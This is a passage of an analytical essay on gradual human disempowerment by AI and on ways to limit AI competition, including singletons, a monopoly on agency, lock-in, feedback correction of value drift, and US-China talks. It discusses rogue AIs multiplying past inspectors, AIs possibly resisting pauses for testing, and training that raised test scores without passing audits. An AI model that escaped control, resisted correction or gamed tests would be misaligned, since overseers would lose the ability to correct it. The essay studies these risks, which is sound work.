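The true rates could also be lower. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Several of the researchers also had a prior interest in the subject. Some work at Anthropic, and two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

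Among conversations that users chose to rate, the proportion with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, though different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. A company that trains its models to earn approval could therefore make this behaviour more common without intending to, and a company that discouraged it might lose customers to competitors.

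The study shows, on a small scale, the process in which people voluntarily hand over decisions and like the result. The rates are too low to suggest that AI has taken over people's lives, and the study can't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive.

### Could people fail to notice a loss of culture?

People notice when they lose a job or a vote. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that a loss of cultural influence is harder to notice, because culture shapes what people want. AI could write most of the stories, choose which ones people see, and replace the friends and teachers who help them work out what they believe. People would not feel this as a loss if their wishes changed to suit the new arrangement.

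An early case was Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The character did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

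Sahoo's argument is awkward to test because complaints about AI culture would mean that people are losing influence, while a lack of complaints could mean that they have already lost it. To avoid depending on complaints, he proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would combine the share of popular works made by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people deal with one another instead of with AIs, and how varied the culture is. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights.

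Such an index could reveal a change that nobody feels, but it couldn't show whether the change is bad, because a machine-written novel can help a reader understand her life and a human influencer can make his followers miserable. A more informative study would ask people what they hope to do over the next five years and later compare their answers with what they did. If heavy users of AI companions drifted further from their earlier plans than similar people who used them little, Sahoo's worry would have real support.

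### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens each loss but none that slows it down. Real societies contain movements and counter-movements, and people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI can replace everyone. Different countries might also take very different paths.

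This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as smooth. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that the tools people would use to resist depend on the influence people are losing.

The outcome may therefore depend on timing. Suppose people's anger is proportional to the share of work that AI has taken from them, x, and their power to disrupt things is proportional to the share they still do, 1 − x. If effective resistance is the product of the two, x(1 − x), it peaks when AI does half the work and has fallen by almost two-thirds by the time AI does 90%. Real politics is messier, and fear of the future could make resistance peak earlier. But resistance that came early and created lasting institutions would achieve far more than resistance that began only once the damage was obvious.

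### Control over AIs, or over what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people don't have to control AIs to stay in control of their food supply, their friendships or the way they live. Similarly, most patients couldn't run a hospital, but they can decide they want a new hip and get one.

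This usefully corrects the idea that people must either command the machines or be their subjects, and it fits Carlsmith's point that human values can still give direction after human labour ends. The definition is also demanding. People are in control only if they can set and change their goals, can notice when things go wrong, have enough power to put them right, and can rely on systems whose own goals fit theirs. Chin and colleagues accept that people could lose this kind of control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupted something people relied on.

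The patient can count on her new hip partly because hospitals need patients' money, courts hear complaints and surgeons want to keep their licences. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken such arrangements. So Chin and colleagues could be right about what people need to keep, and Kulveit and colleagues about why it may be hard to keep.

Several observations would help to settle these disputes.

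| Where to look | What would suggest that people are losing influence | What would suggest that they can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Labour's share falls most in industries that adopt AI fastest | Labour's share falls equally in industries that use little AI |
| Ownership | New AI companies stay in few hands, or their managers ignore shareholders | Ordinary households own more of these companies as wages fall, and their votes change what the companies do |
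| Government | States that come to live on AI companies' taxes spend less on citizens and listen to them less | Such states keep schools and free elections even when AI companies object |
| Culture | Heavy users of AI drift away from plans they made earlier | Heavy users carry out more of their plans than similar people do |
| Resistance | Voters win restrictions that soon lapse under competition | Voters reverse a decision to automate, and the reversal lasts |

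The best evidence of whether people still have influence will come from cases where they want something that AI-run institutions would gain by refusing. When the interests of both align, people can get what they want even without influence.

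## Could competition be limited enough to preserve human values?

Institutions run by AIs might refuse people what they want simply because a rival that spent nothing on people would grow faster. The direct remedy would be to limit competition. Bostrom argued in 2004 that if unregulated evolution favours minds without consciousness, love or play, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making body at the top) could preserve those things, because nothing else could control evolution.

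### Changing what wins

One way to control evolution is to prevent harmful kinds of mind from appearing. Bostrom thought this could never be a complete solution. Minds change as they learn, so a society would have to forbid most experiments. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and he saw no ethical way to remove them from the population.

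He preferred to change which traits lead to success. A government could ban mindless workers, but it would lose everything they produce. It would do better to tax them and subsidise minds whose lives have worth. Mindless workers that didn't crowd out other minds could even be useful by making everyone richer.

Suppose again that one group of AIs grows its wealth by 10% a year and another by only 9%, because it spends part of its income on people. The faster group owns a quarter of all wealth. A government can tax away 0.75 percentage points of the faster group's growth and give the proceeds to the slower group. Both then grow by 9.25% a year, and the slower group's share stops falling.

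But a neighbouring country might have no such tax and contain only the faster group. If the two economies start at the same size, the neighbour's will be twice as large after 100 years and about 30 times as large after 500. Selection then acts on countries instead of individuals, and a government that foresaw this might repeal the tax long before it fell behind. This is why Bostrom thought a single authority had to cover everyone.

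Private generosity probably wouldn't be enough either. A million people might all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference, and spend the money on something else.

Bostrom also considered whether good agents could survive a war among AIs by joining the winning side. This might work if AIs could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, because stronger members could not later turn on weaker ones. But a permanent alliance that ruled everyone would be a singleton, and war would be a destructive way to create one.

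Such an authority could have few laws and leave most people alone, as long as it could step in when something threatened those laws. To keep control across space, it could give every colony ship a basic desire to obey its laws and to build only successors that share that desire. Bostrom suggested postponing distant settlement until engineers could do this reliably.

### A monopoly on agency

In 2023, Beren proposed a "monopoly on agency" as a remedy, which would stop AIs from evolving by eliminating variation, selection or differences in reproduction. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* doesn't describe the policies in detail, but the table shows what each might involve.

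| What to eliminate | A policy that would do it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | License a few models and forbid owners to change them | AIs couldn't learn at work, and every copy would share the same flaws |
| Selection | Hand out chips by lottery, whatever an AI earns | Useful AIs would get no more chips than useless ones |
| Differences in reproduction | Let every line of AIs run the same number of copies | Inspectors would have to count the copies in every data centre |

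In the Price equation, a lottery makes the selection term zero on average, and equal quotas make it exactly zero. Neither affects the other term, the change between an AI and its successors, so values could still drift as AIs learned, even if no AI outcompeted another.

Enforcement would be hard because models are easy to turn into agents. Training a large model is expensive, but Beren noted that making it an agent takes little more than a program that keeps calling it. A regulator would have to watch everyone who had a capable model, not only the few companies able to train one.

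To shrink a population of unlicensed agents, inspectors have to shut down more than half of them in every doubling time, for as long as anyone keeps releasing new ones. Beren expected a "constant battle against entropy" rather than a final victory. Suppose the agents double in number every day. If inspectors then shut down 40% of them, the population still grows by 20% a day, so a thousand agents become a million in 38 days. If inspectors shut down 60%, the population shrinks by 20% a day, and a thousand agents are gone in about a month.

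He thought a singleton or people who had merged with AIs might hold this monopoly, but that neither was the default outcome. People would also start from a worse position now than in 2023, because AI agents are already numerous enough to have their own social network. Most agents still depend on models that companies build and can withdraw, so AI remains domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But a monopoly on agency would require much closer control.

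### Could an authority keep its values for millions of years?

An authority that controlled evolution would also have to keep its own values from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that this will be technically possible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It does not predict that people will build such an authority.

Past governments fell to foreign armies, lost their leaders to old age, faced rebellions by their own soldiers, or changed as new technology spread new values. A world government staffed by loyal AIs would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would neither die nor rebel. It could also record its aims in much more detail than any written constitution. A future court could start up a stored mind and ask it about a case its makers never imagined, just as the Bible's writers never imagined genetic engineering.

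Computers can copy such a mind exactly and compare the copies to find damage. Suppose three copies answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 1% chance of error. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. If the copies are on different continents, no local accident can destroy them all.

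The calculation assumes the errors are independent. If all the copies make the same mistake in one case in a thousand because they learned from the same faulty data, three copies fail about 0.13% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

Voting also does little against deliberate change. An attacker who can rewrite two of the three copies wins every vote, and one who can rewrite the program that counts the votes doesn't need to change the copies. If the same argument changes the minds of all three copies, they will still agree with each other, so voting won't correct the change.

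Finnveden and colleagues accept that copying an AI exactly doesn't prevent its values from drifting, because it has to keep learning about a changing world. They suggest resetting most AIs often, and having AIs that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For an important new decision, the authority could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and let them debate. The authority could also forbid anyone to study an idea that still threatened its values, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

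They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant one could do that. Stagnation may therefore be the safest way to preserve values, though it is also one of the least attractive.

This argument also assumes that the authority already dominates the world. The authority can spend years testing an AI because no rival will overtake it in the meantime. Lock-in therefore explains how a singleton could make peace last, but not how competing powers could create a singleton.

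### Correcting AIs as they change

Values don't have to be perfect at the start if people can keep correcting them. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (Beren, 2025) applies this idea to recursive self-improvement. Beren uses the analogy of a flight to Mars, in which real spacecraft measure their position and correct their course on the way. He imagines engineers who instead launch a rocket at exactly the right angle and never steer it. Slight turbulence makes it miss by millions of kilometres, and they wrongly conclude that space travel is impossible.

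Steering an AI would require tests that detect changes in its values, a definition of the values it should have, and reliable ways to move it back towards them. Beren thinks this may be feasible. People can inspect an AI's weights and retrain it, and simple devices often control complicated systems. A thermostat, for example, can control a room's temperature without predicting how the air will move.

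The corrections must come quickly, though. Suppose an AI's deviation from its intended values grows by 10% in each generation. Without correction, it is 117 times as large after 50 generations. If engineers measure the deviation in every generation and subtract half of it, it shrinks by 40% a generation and soon almost disappears. But if their measurements are three generations old, they keep correcting after the AI has returned to its target, and the deviation swings from one side of the target to the other, with each swing about a third larger than the last.

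Beren proposes pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement for as long as the tests take. This is sensible for a single AI, and he expects that a mostly aligned one would not resist. But developers who skip the pauses gain an advantage over competitors who don't. If a company trains for four months and then tests for two, a rival that never tests completes three rounds a year while the company completes two. Feedback from the tests could make alignment much easier, but it would work better if competitors agreed to slow down.

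The tests are another weak point. In Anthropic's experiments, described earlier, some training improved a model's score on one test but not on separate audits. Selection among AIs depends on everything they do, including behavior that engineers don't measure and so can't correct. *Out of Control* (2025) adds that many current alignment methods have no formal worst-case guarantee, and that there is little research on whether different methods work together.

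### What if competition never ends?

Both lock-in and the strategy-stealing assumption rely on agents being able to pass on their values intact. But guarding against value drift slows an agent down, while an agent that is indifferent to what its successors value may have many successors that share none of its values. Competition may therefore favour an intermediate level of stability, and values would then keep changing as long as there were better designs to find.

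Human history offers some support for this. Governments that try hardest to control what their citizens say and think haven't generally become the most powerful. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies spread their founders' language and customs around the world. Agents probably gain more from taking risks with their values at a frontier, where there is unclaimed territory or a new kind of mind to exploit, than in a settled region.

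A singleton might not escape competition. Its departments could compete for budgets, and the winners might be good at little besides winning budgets. If it suppressed all internal competition, it could become too rigid to notice its own mistakes. Groups that left for distant stars at close to the speed of light would also be hard to govern.

Finnveden and colleagues have a reasonable reply to part of this. An authority with overwhelming power doesn't need to be the most efficient competitor, because it can immediately stop any faction that gains a small advantage. But this depends on the authority remaining competent and its AIs staying loyal, and endless small contests within the authority could undermine both.

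If competition continues, its outcome may still depend on how it begins. People carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since, because later adaptations built on earlier ones. The values of the first advanced AIs could similarly influence later AIs, even if none of those values lasts unchanged. Relying entirely on an AI that is decent only because it obeys people would then be unwise, since obedience might be among the first traits to disappear. Developers would have reason to build AIs that people would be glad to see flourish on their own terms.

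This is a good argument against counting on permanent control, but temporary control could still be useful. Limits that lasted a century could give people time to learn which values survive in AIs.

### The dangers of control

Carlsmith favours considerable limits on competition, at least for power-maximisers, but he finds the powers needed to impose them frightening. An authority might have to forbid certain values and restrict reproduction, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one would overthrow him. An authority that destroys every potential competitor could destroy many minds that would have done no harm.

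People who propose such an authority usually imagine the best version of it, but Carlsmith warns that they may get a worse one. It could be tyrannical or just incompetent. Like a medieval guild, it might keep out newcomers mainly because they do the work better. Even a well-meaning authority could impose one culture on everyone and end most discovery. Bostrom likewise warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime worldwide and permanent.

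The surveillance might be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the size of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than the world now spends on its armed forces.

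The methods that keep an authority's AIs loyal, which include constantly resetting them and testing them under stress, might harm them on an enormous scale if they are conscious. Finnveden and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. In that case, the authority might preserve human values in its laws while violating them in how it treats most of the minds it governs.

In a series of essays, Carlsmith discusses Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values of future minds. He rejects parts of the complaint but thinks it raises a real concern. Parents also shape their children's values, but most people would object if parents could make those values impossible to change.

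An authority could reduce the danger by protecting a process instead of a list of values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those that people endorse, such as the results of votes. It might permanently ban doomsday weapons and leave most other questions to each generation. This seems much better than fixing today's opinions forever, but someone would still have to decide who may vote when a mind can copy itself a billion times.

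Limits that are narrow and easy to repeal are the best place to start. People can usually tighten a limit that proves too weak, provided that competition hasn't yet gone too far, but if an authority becomes a tyranny with perfectly loyal AI police, there may be nobody left who can remove it.

### Measures that need no world authority

Beren hopes that a large aligned majority could contain the occasional rogue AI, which would require the least central control. The majority would have to act before the rogue had made many copies of itself, and it would need a way to share the costs. Suppose a rogue will cost each of 100 AIs 1 unit, and stopping it costs 5. An AI that acted alone would spend 5 units to save itself 1, although the group would save 100. If each AI pays 0.05 units into a common fund, the fund can pay one of them to stop the rogue.

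That fund is a small government, and it would have to make sure everyone paid. But it wouldn't need the power to decide what its members may value. The arrangement would probably work well against theft or sabotage, which hurt most AIs. It would work less well against an AI that harmed only people, unless the majority still cared about them.

Beren also hopes that AIs aligned to different values will have enough values in common to protect people. Whether they do depends on which values overlap and how many AIs have to agree. Suppose each of ten powerful AIs has an independent 90% chance of caring about some human interest, such as clean air. The chance that most of them care about it is 99.8%, but the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Overlapping values would then protect an interest that depends on majority decisions, but not one that any single AI could destroy, for example by releasing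 an engineered disease.

As with the three copies, shared errors weaken this protection. Ten AIs built from the same base model might all lack the same value. Aligning AIs in varied ways makes it less likely that they all fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. It therefore makes sense to vary most of their values but give them all the same strict rules against the few acts that would let a single AI ruin everything.

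States could establish such rules by agreement, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually help to enforce them. Two governments that distrust each other might jointly design an AI whose only goal is to uphold their treaty, and give it the power to do so. Each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the AI, and nobody can yet inspect an AI well enough to verify this.

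Until then, governments would need to detect cheating themselves. Suppose a government gains 2 units if it exceeds a limit on AI without being caught, and loses 8 if its rival finds out. The limit holds as long as the chance of discovery is above 20%. If better AI raises the gain from cheating to 24, the chance has to be above 75%. Inspections would therefore have to improve as AI became more valuable, and a treaty that works today could fail later even if neither side became less honest.

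### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, moved quickly in 2026 but have produced few commitments. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first dialogue had taken place by late September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails on AI.

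During President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages set no limit on what either country may build.

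Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

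An incident channel between two countries could prevent a war if one mistook a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't slow the race that might produce such an AI. Requiring human involvement in military decisions would limit competition directly, because removing humans could make an army faster. But "involvement" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a thousand at once, and each side would find it hard to check what the other was doing.

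A stronger agreement wouldn't need many members at first. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power, so limits that both enforced could cover most of the hardware on which AIs might multiply. But BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The United States was still trying to widen its lead while it discussed guardrails, and China would find it difficult to accept a limit that froze that lead.
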